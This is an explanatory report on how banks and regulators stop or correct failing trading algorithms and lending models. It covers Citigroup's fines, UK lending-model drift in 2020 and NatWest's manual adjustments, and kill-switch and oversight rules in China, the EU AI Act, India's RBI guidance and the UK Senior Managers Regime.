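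The fines also covered failings from before the day of the sale. The FCA based its calculation on the revenue of the desks involved since May 2013, the month in which New York received the block that London lacked. The Prudential Regulation Authority penalised failings between April 2018 and May 2022, and considered them worse because Citigroup had received so many warnings. It had criticised Citigroup's controls every year from 2018 to 2021, and in August 2020 it wrote to a number of firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. Citigroup's own auditors found in June 2018 that it might be unable to monitor properly the use of its kill switches and the return to normal business afterwards. In another part of the firm, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they did not know they needed.

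Citigroup responded to the warnings by fixing a significant majority of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had found, and it kept the regulator informed. The case shows that a large bank can spend years improving its controls and still miss a simple one. Citigroup probably missed it partly because it tested the controls within each system separately and never sent a trade through the whole chain, from the order screen to the bank's books. A reviewer appointed at the regulator's request found this testing inadequate.

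Several of the weaknesses involved more than one system. The order system lost its price feed and displayed a misleading total, and the trading system accepted what the order system sent. A filter then kept most of the alerts from the second monitoring team. Each part could pass its own test with good data. A test of the whole chain might have switched off the price feed in a copy of the systems, sent through an absurdly large basket on a day when the usual monitoring team was away, and timed how long it took somebody to call the trader.

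### The FCA's review of 2025

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how well ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, were complying with RTS 6. The firms varied in size, but none was a bank like Citigroup, and ten firms are too few to represent the whole market. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met firms to look at particular areas more closely.

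The FCA found that testing varied widely between firms. The better firms ran simulations often, not only before launching a new algorithm. They simulated past periods of market stress and added new episodes soon after they happened. Firms also introduced algorithms slowly, with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Other firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few kinds of market, and some firms had no written procedure for testing. Firms that bought algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations, which is a weakness if the supplier does not know what other systems the algorithm will be connected to.

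All ten firms had adequate limits that applied before orders left the firm. Many placed these limits on an internal server, so that an order that breached them could not reach the market. But some had not recorded clearly who was responsible for the limits, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. A few lists of algorithms did not show who was allowed to operate them. These gaps could delay the response to an emergency, because staff would first have to find out whom to call.

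The FCA checked whether the firms had addressed every part of RTS 6, including the kill switch requirement, but its published findings do not mention kill switches. They also give no figures for how quickly firms could cancel their orders, although firms covered by SS5/18 have been asked to assess this since 2018. The findings therefore do not show whether a typical trading firm could stop faster than Citigroup did.

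The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. It asked two of the ten for attestations, which are formal confirmations that a firm will fix a problem, according to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request. By September 2025 it had made no further data requests.

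## Lending and fraud models in the pandemic of 2020

In 2020 many of the models that British banks used for lending began to produce wrong results, although the software worked as designed. The models had been trained on data from years when people who lost their income usually fell behind on their debts, and the pandemic weakened that link within weeks. Banks had no faulty router to disconnect, as at Knight, or mistaken order to cancel, as at Citigroup. They mostly kept the models running, corrected the results by hand and tightened the rules governing the models.

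The best evidence is about models that estimate losses on loans a bank has already made. Many of these are conventional statistical models rather than AI, but a machine-learning model trained on the same history would have the same problem. There is much less evidence about fraud models.

### Why past data stopped predicting default

Suppose a bank has 10,000 personal loans. Its model has learned that 20% of borrowers who have just missed a payment default within a year, compared with 1% of those who are up to date. In an ordinary recession, 600 borrowers lose their jobs and miss a payment. The model then predicts 214 defaults, 120 among the 600 and 94 among the other 9,400.

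In 2020 the same 600 people could ask for a payment holiday, a pause of up to three months that they could take twice. The bank's records would show no missed payments, so the model would treat all 10,000 borrowers as up to date and predict 100 defaults. If the 600 were still as likely to default once the holidays ended, the model would be predicting less than half the defaults it should. Payment holidays were common. Lloyds Banking Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020* reports around 1.3 million of them, and NatWest's *Final Results* for the year reports about 258,000 on mortgages alone.

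Models that predict defaults from the state of the economy made the opposite error, predicting too many defaults. In their training data, deep recessions brought waves of defaults, and the economy shrank far more in spring 2020 than in any period that data covered. But the government was paying much of the wages of furloughed staff and guaranteeing loans to businesses. The extra defaults that NatWest's models predicted had still not appeared by the end of the year, according to NatWest Group's *Risk and capital management report*.

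A fraud model can fail in a similar way. If it treats a sudden change in spending as suspicious, it may flag a card as stolen when a customer who has always shopped in person starts buying groceries online. Lockdowns pushed many customers into that change at once. The bank would at least hear about the mistake quickly, because people complain when their cards stop working, whereas a bad loan can go unnoticed for a year.

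The pandemic caused both data drift and concept drift, according to *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020), the Bank of England's report on a survey it carried out in August 2020. Data drift is a change in the incoming data, such as the jump in online shopping. Concept drift is a change in what the same data means, as when a clean payment record stops being a sign of financial health.

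### The Bank of England's survey

The Bank received answers from 17 British banks and nine foreign banks operating in the UK, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. About 35% of them, or nine banks, reported that their machine-learning models had performed worse because of the pandemic. Bholat and colleagues thought the cause was probably large changes in unemployment and mortgage relief, after which banks had to recalibrate both machine-learning and traditional models.

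The survey was voluntary, and the Bank asked only whether an effect was small or large, so the results do not show how wrong the models were or how much money depended on them. The question about performance covered all of a bank's machine-learning applications together, so the effects on lending and fraud models cannot be separated. The Bank also did not ask what each bank had done about the problem.

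The true share may well have been higher than a third, because many payment holidays were still running in August and banks could hardly have known yet whether their default predictions were right. Even so, half of the respondents said that machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said they had become less important. Some reported trouble hiring and keeping the skilled staff they would need to correct a failing model.

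### What the banks changed

NatWest's lending to individuals was largely automated. A model gave each applicant a credit score, and the system compared it with the bank's lending rules. When the outlook worsened, NatWest changed the scores it would accept and the maximum size of a new mortgage relative to the home's value, and it asked self-employed applicants for more information. The model kept scoring applicants, but fewer would pass. Changing the lending rules is a practical way to restrain a lending model because one change affects every new application and staff can reverse it later.

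The government removed the credit assessment for Bounce Back Loans, a scheme for small businesses, and guaranteed 100% of each loan. NatWest approved about 282,000 of these loans in 2020. The taxpayer was in effect the fallback for the credit model, but banks cannot include that fallback in their own plans.

In mortgage lending, the human part of the process failed first because valuers could not visit homes between April and June. NatWest Group suspended applications that needed a physical inspection and continued with those that qualified for a remote or automated valuation. A crisis can therefore disable a manual fallback while the automated system keeps working. Switching to an older model is another common fallback, and India's draft rules would allow it, but it would not have helped much either because the older model was also trained on pre-pandemic data.

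Retraining models on data from 2020 could have made them worse. They might have learned that people can lose their jobs and still repay their loans, which was true only while the state was supporting them. Saporta (2021), in *Thematic feedback from the 2020/2021 round of written auditor reporting*, found that some banks had postponed planned recalibrations for this reason and then had a backlog of models built on data that was several years old. Saporta was an executive director at the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). Her letter drew on reports that the PRA requests each year from the auditors of the largest British lenders, with balance sheets above £50 billion, according to the accountancy body ICAEW.

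Banks relied on manual adjustments to their models' results during the pandemic. An international accounting standard, IFRS 9, requires banks to set money aside for the losses they expect on their loans. In June 2020, adjustments reduced the models' estimates of those losses by about 9% on average, mainly because staff expected government support to prevent many of the predicted defaults. A year later, adjustments increased the estimates by about 21%. By then the models predicted low losses because the economic outlook had improved and borrowers' records looked healthy, but staff did not believe losses would stay that low.

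### How an override works

In the earlier example, the model predicts 100 defaults. If the bank loses £5,000 on each, it sets aside £500,000. Credit staff who know about the payment holidays might propose treating the 600 borrowers as if they had missed a payment. The prediction would then rise to 214 defaults and the expected loss to £1.07 million, so the adjustment would be £570,000.

The PRA has since described how a bank should handle a proposal to adjust a model's results, in its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023). The principles apply to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The model's owner or developer must link the adjustment to a specific weakness in the model and plan how to fix it. If the model is important, senior management or a body such as the risk committee approves the adjustment. Independent reviewers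 check the data and reasoning behind the adjustment, and managers see the model's results with and without it.

According to Standard Chartered's *Annual Report 2025*, the bank's validation team must review any adjustment to a model that materially affects the accounts, and a designated approver must sign it off before the bank uses it. This process would be too slow for a trading algorithm, but it suits accounts that a bank publishes a few times a year.

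Banks have no standard formula for the size of an adjustment. During the pandemic, some banks changed the risk ratings of every borrower in a hard-hit industry. Others examined a sample of loans and applied what they found to similar ones. Sampling takes more work but is less likely to penalise a healthy business for belonging to a struggling industry.

SS1/23 sets no maximum life for an adjustment. The bank must decide in advance what would justify reducing or removing it, and how long it can be used before the model should be revalidated and repaired. In the example, the bank could remove each borrower's adjustment after six months of normal payments. It should probably also set a review date, because nobody at Citigroup reviewed the price threshold after loosening it in March 2020.

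If adjusting the model is not enough, the PRA expects the bank to consider restricting it, for instance by allowing its use only under strict controls or forbidding it for certain purposes. Banks should also set a limit on how far a model's performance may fall before staff add controls, such as an alternative model.

### NatWest's £995 million

NatWest Group's adjustments more than tripled, from £282 million at the end of 2019 to £995 million at the end of 2020. The bank grouped them by reason.

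| Reason for the adjustment | End of 2019 | End of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrations that would have lowered expected losses, held back | £1 million | £49 million |
| Economic uncertainty | £202 million | £878 million |
| Other weaknesses in the models | £79 million | £68 million |
| Total | £282 million | £995 million |

In the smallest item for 2020, NatWest managers overruled the bank's model monitoring and kept £49 million in reserve. The monitoring had indicated that some models were predicting too many losses. The usual response would have been to recalibrate the models and release the money, but managers judged that customers were paying on time only because of the support they were receiving.

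Judgement played a larger part in the £878 million, which included £450 million for business lending because managers feared that recovering bad debts would take longer and bring in less than in the past. All the adjustments went through the bank's formal approval process for provisions.

The £995 million does not include changes that staff made inside the models. They delayed predicted defaults by up to 12 months and capped the default rates predicted by the business-lending models at three times the peak rates of the global financial crisis. They also set the probability of each economic scenario themselves, giving the worst one a 10% chance. NatWest had previously based these probabilities on 1,000 runs of a model, but found that this no longer produced meaningful results.

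### Knowing when to step in

Slow drift in a lending model does not trigger an alarm, because banks usually check the model by back-testing, which compares its predictions with later outcomes. Suppose a borrower lost their job in April 2020 and took two payment holidays. The first missed payment would come in October, and the loan would be 90 days overdue, a common definition of default, only in January 2021. The bank would wait nine months for evidence that its April prediction was wrong. Saporta found that monitoring had picked up some of the deterioration but not its full scale, partly because of this delay.

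A bank can get an earlier warning by checking whether conditions have moved outside the range in which a model is reliable, which the PRA calls the model's operating boundaries. At the end of 2019, the worst scenario that NatWest used to estimate loan losses had the British economy shrinking by 1.8% over a year. In 2020 the fall reached 21.5%. A trigger based on economic output would have prompted staff to question the models long before the loans went bad. But Saporta found only one bank that had analysed which of its models had probably passed their breaking point.

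Such a trigger would have been less useful against the second error, when payment records looked unusually healthy. To catch that error, a bank would need to track something outside the model, such as the number of customers on payment holidays, and treat a sharp rise as a reason to distrust the model's favourable results. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) called for more continuous monitoring and validation of models, in place of occasional tests. More frequent checks would help a fraud model considerably, but they would help a lending model less unless they covered its inputs and the conditions around it, because defaults would still take as long to appear.

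### Are the adjustments arbitrary?

Banks' adjustments varied widely. In June 2020 they ranged from a cut of more than 30% to an increase of 73%, and a year later from an increase of 7% to one of 78%. Differences in the banks' loans and models explain some of this variation, but probably not all of it. Saporta also found that some banks had raised the probability of their bad scenarios quite late, without robust supporting analysis. Adjustments also affect reported profits, which gives managers a motive to prefer an adjustment of a particular size.

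The models' outputs were sometimes implausible. Barclays told analysts that at the end of 2020 its models alone would have released a significant amount of the money set aside for bad loans, while the outlook was still very uncertain. Its managers made adjustments of £1.4 billion instead. In March 2020 the PRA had also discouraged banks from greatly overstating their expected losses, because this might make credit harder to get, according to ICAS's *PRA guidance on applying IFRS 9, Financial Instruments, during the COVID-19 outbreak*. When the PRA finalised SS1/23 three years later, it changed the text to acknowledge adjustments as an important tool for managing risk, according to its *PS6/23* (2023).

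Banks therefore had strong reasons to use human judgement in 2020, but this does not show that the judgements were good. To find out whether its experts improved on the model's estimate, a bank has to compare actual losses with the estimate both before and after the experts adjusted it, as Saporta recommended in 2021.

Banks can also keep adjustments after the reason for them has gone, although in 2021 the PRA was more worried that banks would remove them too soon. Few banks had worked out which problems came from temporary distortions in the data and which from permanent weaknesses in the models. NatWest's models did not capture the risk that customers with interest-only mortgages could not repay the capital, so the bank had an adjustment for it of £15 million in 2019 and £13 million in 2020. The reason was sound, but under SS1/23 a bank would now be expected to ask whether an adjustment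 that keeps returning is a sign that the model needs rebuilding.

### What supervisors have found since

Many banks have since changed or are replacing the models the 2020 figures describe, but the PRA is still concerned about some of the same weaknesses. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA Dear CFO letter* (2024), the PRA told banks in September 2024 that model risk remained elevated and that they should check whether their adjustments were complete. By then the main worry was higher interest rates.

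A year later, *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* (Bailey, 2025) again described model risk as elevated. Adjustments for borrowers who might struggle with higher costs had generally shrunk, in some cases because those costs had already affected many of the loans. Similarly, Standard Chartered's adjustment for commercial property in China fell from $70 million to $36 million during 2025, as borrowers repaid and the bank used part of the adjustment to cover losses.

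Some banks now require operating boundaries for every new lending model and regularly check whether current and forecast conditions fall inside them. Others had no such process in 2025 and no plans for one. Bailey also asked banks to monitor their models' results with and without adjustments, much as Saporta had four years earlier. Auditors expected banks to need several more years to fully meet SS1/23, and the PRA asked them to report on their progress in 2026.

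Banks still need human judgement after they replace an old model. Bailey expected gaps in monitoring newer models trained on recent data, because the loans they assess take time to go bad. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft recommends continued monitoring of AI after a firm starts using it. For the first year or two of a new lending model, the bank may have to watch borrowers and the economy more closely than the model's record, which will still be too short to prove much.

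## Laws that require a way to stop the system: China, the European Union and India

In 2020 British banks decided largely for themselves how to correct a failing lending model, but some laws give banks less choice. In 2018 China made human intervention compulsory when AI investment services disrupt the market. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, requires a way to stop systems that score people's credit, but this requirement does not apply until December 2027. The Reserve Bank of India issued draft guidance on model risk in June 2026 and the final version on 3 December.

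China's regulators wanted to protect markets, the EU wanted to protect people's health, safety and rights, and the Reserve Bank of India was concerned about how heavily banks rely on models. Their rules therefore treat the same practical questions differently.

| Question | China, 2018 | EU AI Act | India, June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off intervention? | AI faults that cause herding and disturb markets | Reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | Model risk above the level the bank accepts |
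| Who must act? | The institution | The bank, through trained people with authority | The bank |
| What replaces the system? | Not specified, but the institution needs a contingency plan | Not specified, but the system must halt in a safe state | Manual work, a substitute or a back-up |
| Is a test compulsory? | No test of the plan | The provider tests the system before use | The bank tests the model under stress |

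### China: when algorithms disturb the market

China's rule is part of the *Guiding Opinions on Regulating the Asset Management Business of Financial Institutions* (2018), which the People's Bank of China issued jointly with the regulators of banking and insurance, securities, and foreign exchange. Regulators enforce the opinions as rules, despite the mild title. One aim of the opinions is to stop risk from spreading between industries, markets and regions, according to the opening principles in SMBC (China)'s bilingual edition, *关于规范金融机构资产管理业务的指导意见*.

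Article 23 covers AI. Defects in an AI model or a system malfunction can cause herding, in which many investors make the same trade at the same time. If this happens and affects the stability of financial markets, the institution must promptly intervene manually and either adjust the AI business or end it. The defects the article mentions include programming errors, poor use of data and algorithms that are too similar to one another.

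A single bank would find it hard to tell when this duty begins. Suppose 20 banks each manage 5 billion yuan with similar algorithms, and each algorithm sells a tenth of its holdings after the market falls by 5%. Each bank sells 500 million yuan, which looks like a cautious response to the fall. Together they sell 10 billion yuan and may push the market down further, but no bank can see the other banks' sales in its own records. A programming error is easier for a bank to find, but it would disturb a whole market only if the bank were a very large trader in that market, as Knight was in some American shares.

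The article also contains preventive duties, which may matter more in practice. Institutions must develop different algorithms for different investment strategies and plan for the market swings their algorithms could cause. They must closely monitor positions and risk limits in AI-managed accounts, and a bank could attach its own triggers to those figures. They must also give regulators the main parameters of their models and the main logic of their investment choices, a requirement that China Daily (2017) had reported in the draft. If the reports are detailed enough, a regulator that receives them from 20 banks is more likely to notice similar algorithms than any one of those banks.

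Article 23 sets no deadline beyond "promptly" and leaves the institution to decide which person or department must intervene and whether to rehearse the plan.

The opinions apply to banks, trust companies, securities firms, fund managers, futures companies and insurance asset managers when they manage clients' money, according to the law firm Guantao's *资管新元年开启*. They also cover private investment funds, except where laws specific to those funds conflict with the opinions. They do not cover a bank's lending and fraud models or its trading with its own money, so China's rule would not have applied to a case like NatWest's in 2020.

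### Two robo-advisers on hold

In December 2021 two large Chinese banks, China Merchants Bank and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, stopped accepting new purchases through their robo-advisers, which recommend investments automatically. China Merchants Bank's service had more than 200,000 customers and had sold over 14 billion yuan of investments since 2016. Existing customers of both services could still withdraw their money or rebalance their holdings, according to 齐 (Qi, 2021), in *智能投顾业务迎整改 两银行按下“暂停键”*, a report in the *China Securities Journal*.

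This does not appear to have been an intervention under Article 23. Industry insiders told the newspaper that the banks were probably making the services comply with regulation, and China Merchants Bank told customers that it was reworking its service to meet the rules. The bank's customer agreement also described the service as a way of selling funds, with customers deciding whether to buy what the system recommended. It is uncertain whether such a service would count as AI asset management.

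The suspension is still a useful example of a safe state. The banks stopped new purchases but let customers withdraw their money, which a full shutdown would have prevented.

In a real case of herding, a bank might need to do nearly the opposite. It would first need to stop automatic rebalancing, which the two banks left running, because the danger would come from the algorithms all rebalancing in the same direction. Whether to block withdrawals would be harder to decide. Customers who take their money out force the funds to sell, which adds to the fall, but blocking withdrawals could frighten other customers into trying to leave too. Article 23 allows a bank to adjust the service without ending it, so the bank has a choice. The bank would be wise to make that choice in its contingency plan, since it would have little time to debate it during a crisis.

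### The European Union: a stop button for credit scoring

The AI Act imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of them, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them credit scores. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system and sells it or puts it into service, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring model is normally both provider and deployer.

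Article 14 mainly requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any result, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

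If the model refuses a self-employed applicant because it has misread one year's accounts, a loan officer can override that decision. But if it is misreading the accounts of every self-employed applicant, correcting the decisions one at a time will be slow, and many applicants will never complain. The bank then has to restrict the model or stop it.

The Act does not define a safe state for credit scoring. Suppose a bank's model decides 4,000 applications a day, and the bank has 25 loan officers who can decide 600 in an eight-hour day, at 20 minutes per application. If the bank stops the model, the queue grows by 3,400 a day and reaches 17,000 after a working week. Automatically refusing everyone in the queue would be unsafe for the applicants, and approving everyone would be unsafe for the bank. A reasonable compromise might be to hold the applications, tell people about the delay, and give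 the officers the urgent cases first, such as a family about to lose a house purchase.

The Act does not require the bank to keep enough loan officers for this or have a substitute model ready. Article 15 mentions back-up and fail-safe plans only as possible ways of making a system robust. A bank could have the required stop button and still be very reluctant to press it, because it has nothing to replace the model with.

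Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support. Authority is important, as Knight's case suggests. A bank whose overseers had to ask a committee before suspending a scoring model would probably struggle to show that they had useful authority.

Under the same article, a bank that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk must suspend it and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the relevant authority. The bank's own losses do not trigger this duty, so a model that approved too many loans in a recession could cost the bank a great deal without clearly requiring suspension. But if the model began refusing more women because more of them had cut their working hours to look after children, the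 bank would have reason to suspect discrimination, which is a matter of fundamental rights.

The approximation for the cost of delay also works here, counting people instead of pounds. If the model wrongly refuses 3% of its 4,000 daily applicants, that is 120 people a day. A bank that compares refusal rates once a month might take 20 working days to notice and another 5 to decide on a suspension. Over those 25 days, it would wrongly refuse 3,000 people. Weekly checks would cut detection to 5 days at most and the total to 1,200 people.

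If banks follow the EU's financial rules on internal governance, the Act treats them as having met their duty to monitor a high-risk system. This concession refers only to monitoring, so they still seem to have a duty to suspend a dangerous system.

Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before it goes into service, against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 27 comes closer to requiring a takeover plan. Before a bank first uses a credit-scoring system, it must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, describe its human oversight, and say what it will do if the risks materialise. The Act does not require the bank to practise any of this, although separate EU rules on digital resilience cover the testing of banks' technology.

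### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the AI Omnibus. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring among the uses that moved to that date.

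The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so it includes both Article 14 and Article 26. One purpose is to give the EU's standards bodies time to finish technical standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A system that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law. The standards could also help settle what counts as an adequate stop procedure for a scoring model. During the delay, banks must still meet a separate duty to support their staff's understanding of AI.

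Some systems may remain exempt even after December 2027. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep an old scoring model outside Articles 14 and 26 by leaving its design alone. This could discourage the bank from improving the model, even after a recession has shown that it needs improvement.

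Many of a bank's other systems are not high-risk under the Act. The entry on credit scoring covers models that assess individuals, not companies, and explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. According to the Act's introductory text, models for calculating a bank's capital requirements should not count as high-risk either. Annex III does not list trading algorithms or systems that manage a bank's cash.

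Article 14 would therefore not apply to the systems a bank is most likely to need to stop in a sudden crisis. In a market crash these are trading algorithms, which RTS 6 already covers. In a run on deposits they are fraud models that hold back legitimate payments, for which the AI Act does not require a stop button. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since heavy duties might discourage banks from using AI against fraud. But a customer whose wages are held up can suffer as much as one who is refused a loan, and usually suffers sooner.

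### India: from draft to final guidance

The Reserve Bank of India's August 2024 draft guidance dealt only with credit models, but its 2026 draft covered every model a lender uses, according to *RBI issues draft ‘Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management’* (2026). A fraud model would therefore come under the same guidance as a credit-scoring model. The 2026 draft applied to institutions ranging from the largest commercial banks to rural co-operative banks and credit information companies.

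Each institution's board decides how much model risk to accept, and paragraph 14 of the draft calls for timely action when a model exceeds that level. The institution could tighten controls, restrict the model's use, repair it or retire it. Suppose a bank tolerates actual defaults up to 25% above a lending model's prediction. If the model predicts 200 defaults and 260 occur, the excess is 30% and the bank should act. Defaults appear slowly, as they did in 2020, so monitoring changes in the incoming data, which the draft also calls for, could provide a more useful warning.

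Paragraph 43 makes models part of a bank's business continuity plan, which should cover models that are unavailable, have failed or have deteriorated in performance. Including deterioration is wise, because a plan only for outages would not have helped with British lending models in 2020. Under the draft, a bank should also be able to recover from a failed change to a model, whereas Knight's engineers could not recover from theirs by removing the new code.

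Under paragraph 54, a bank should test how an AI model behaves in unusual conditions, including abnormal inputs and deliberate manipulation. A missing price is an abnormal input, so a thorough test might have exposed the misleading total in Citigroup's order system. However, these tests cover the model's behaviour, and a model can pass them all even if the staff who would take over from it have never tried to do so.

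Paragraph 60 calls for ways to override, suspend or deactivate an AI model, including a kill switch. A bank may be unable to switch off an outside supplier's model, because other customers are using it too. The bank would then need a kill switch in its own systems that stops cases going to the supplier and sends them to the fallback instead. The draft also warns that a supplier's updates may change how a model behaves, so a bank might need this switch even when it has changed nothing itself.

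The draft's next three paragraphs cover the people who oversee the system. They warn about automation bias and fatigue, call for expert staff, and ask banks to review their interventions, overrides, incidents and near misses periodically and use the results to improve their oversight. Knight's loss of nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 is the kind of incident such a review should catch. A review can also reveal that staff aren't really checking a model's decisions. If they overrode it 5 times in 10,000 decisions, the model may be excellent, or the staff may have stopped checking. The bank could find out by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the staff reject.

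Under the draft, the board's risk committee would approve high-risk models before use, oversee AI models and review reports of breaches. But a board committee is unlikely to assemble within minutes, and the draft did not specify who may operate the kill switch in the meantime or require a drill.

### What changed in the final version

According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, the final guidance keeps human oversight and kill switches, but the Reserve Bank declined some respondents' requests to standardise them. The board must approve a policy on model risk, which each institution can fit to its size and the models it uses. The Reserve Bank set no date for compliance, so a bank can decide when to start.

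Reports disagree about who approves high-risk models. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, says a senior management committee does, while EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) still names the board's risk committee. Kumari is more likely to be right, because the EconoTimes article also uses the draft's term, a board-approved "framework", which Mint says the Reserve Bank replaced with a policy. If managers do approve these models, the people who know why the bank accepted a model will be easier to reach when it goes wrong.

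Another change allows banks to use a model before validating it, in exceptional circumstances and with suitable controls and approvals. This could help a bank that has just stopped a failing model and needs another quickly, but the replacement could have faults that nobody has checked for. A bank that expects to rely on the exception would do better to validate its fallback model before a crisis.

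The final guidance also defines a model more narrowly. The draft included "decision-based rules", but the final version excludes systems that follow fixed rules and do not use statistical, financial or similar techniques. Knight's router would probably fall outside this definition, and so might the fixed rules that a bank uses as a fallback when it stops an AI model. The Reserve Bank still expects appropriate risk management for such systems when they are material to the business. Fallback rules that had to clear most of a bank's payments would surely be material.

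Kumari reports that AI that can use other systems and act on its own faces extra requirements, including human oversight and checks on its output.

### How exact should a law be?

The older European rules on trading algorithms, which require yearly tests and alerts within five seconds, are more exact than any of these three texts. The AI rules set no comparable time limit, perhaps because they cover such varied work. Cancelling an unfilled order is much the same at every trading firm, but a five-second limit would be pointless for a model whose mistakes take months to appear. A regulator could still require each bank to set its own time limits, write them down and show that it can meet them.

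The penalties also differ. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a company that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. India's text is guidance with no start date, although a supervisor has other ways to press a bank that ignores it.

International banks will have to combine these rules. Mint reports that foreign banks in India may rely on their group's policies if these are at least as strict as the Reserve Bank's guidance, but that local managers remain accountable for the results of the models they use. Suppose a European bank runs a lending model from Frankfurt and uses it in Mumbai. To answer for the model's results, the Mumbai managers need the authority to disconnect their branch from it, even when its owners in Frankfurt are unavailable.

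## Who answers for the decision in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no law like the EU's AI Act. It relies mainly on the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, under which named executives answer for each important part of a bank, including the AI it uses. This gives them a strong personal reason to prepare for a failure. Each bank must still decide who may stop a system that fails overnight, because the regime does not specify this.

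### Named managers and reasonable steps

Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had found it hard to hold individual bankers responsible for decisions taken by committees. It has applied to banks since March 2016. Regulators must approve anyone who takes a senior management function, one of a fixed list of top jobs that includes chief executive and chief risk officer. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. The bank also keeps a map of how these statements fit together, so that every important responsibility is assigned to someone.

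If a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area, but it must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A manager is therefore not automatically to blame when a model fails. If a lending model wrongly refused thousands of applicants, for example, the manager would have a good defence if they had read the refusal rates every week and paid for a fallback, but a much weaker one if they had never asked how the bank would notice such a fault.

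The regime's conduct rules for senior managers also use a reasonable-steps standard. In 2018 many customers of the British bank TSB lost access to their accounts when it moved them to a new computer platform. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running the platform.

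The TSB case involved no AI, but many banks now depend on suppliers for AI in much the same way. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October. Among the 105 firms that answered in full, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems rated highly material. For those systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. After the TSB case, a supplier's assurance alone seems a weak defence.

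The certification part of the regime covers less senior staff who could do serious harm in their jobs. The bank, not the regulator, checks that they are fit for the work. These staff include people who approve trading algorithms or monitor whether the algorithms comply with the rules. There seems to be no equivalent category for staff who run lending or fraud models, although broader categories may cover some of them.

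### Which manager answers for an AI system

The FCA and the PRA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that banks did not need a new senior management function for AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The firm expects attention to fall on the chief operations function in many cases, because the person in that role is normally responsible for technology. A bank could also argue that responsibility belongs with its chief risk officer or the head of the business that uses the system.

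| Role | What this manager could answer for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chief operations officer | The technology, its suppliers and keeping the service running | May not know which clients or trades a stop would affect |
| Chief risk officer | Limits, validation and independent challenge | Does not run the system and may hear of trouble late |
| Head of the business line | The system's results and their effect on clients | Loses revenue when the system stops |

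In its model risk principles, SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) asks banks to give a suitable senior manager overall responsibility for the framework that governs their models. The PRA does not prescribe the job title, and a bank may name more than one person. Each model also has an owner, who is usually much closer to the work. Naming a senior manager therefore does not settle who should act if the bank's currency model starts losing money overnight.

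The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to answer for AI in their own areas and to take responsibility for its risks from the design stage, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). This is probably the best starting point, since the head of mortgages knows far more about a mortgage model's consequences than an operations chief who is also responsible for every other system in the bank.

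Responsibility can become unclear when several departments share one AI system. Suppose a supplier updates a language model that four departments use, and the new version misreads payslips. The operations chief received notice of the update, but the head of mortgages sees the unusual loan refusals. Each could reasonably think the other is dealing with the problem. The bank can prevent this by writing down which of them decides whether to suspend the model for mortgages.

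### From the executive to the duty manager

A senior manager who works 50 hours a week is at work for about 30% of the week. If faults in a round-the-clock system are equally likely at any hour, about 70% of them begin when that manager is off work. Even during office hours, the manager is more likely to be in a meeting than monitoring a model.

Senior managers may delegate, but they still answer for the result. The conduct rules require them to take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee that person effectively. A written delegation lets the executive show that the bank prepared for a fault, and lets the duty manager show that they had permission to act. Nobody at Knight Capital seems to have had such a document in 2012.

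For the currency model, the delegation could allow the duty manager to withdraw all quotes, without asking anyone first, if the model loses £500,000 within five minutes or there is another good reason to think it is malfunctioning. The duty manager would then have to telephone the head of the desk within ten minutes of the stop. The document should also say that nobody will be disciplined for an honest false alarm. It is better to give the power to a post than to a named person, so that someone still holds it when people go on holiday or resign, provided the rota always shows who holds the post.

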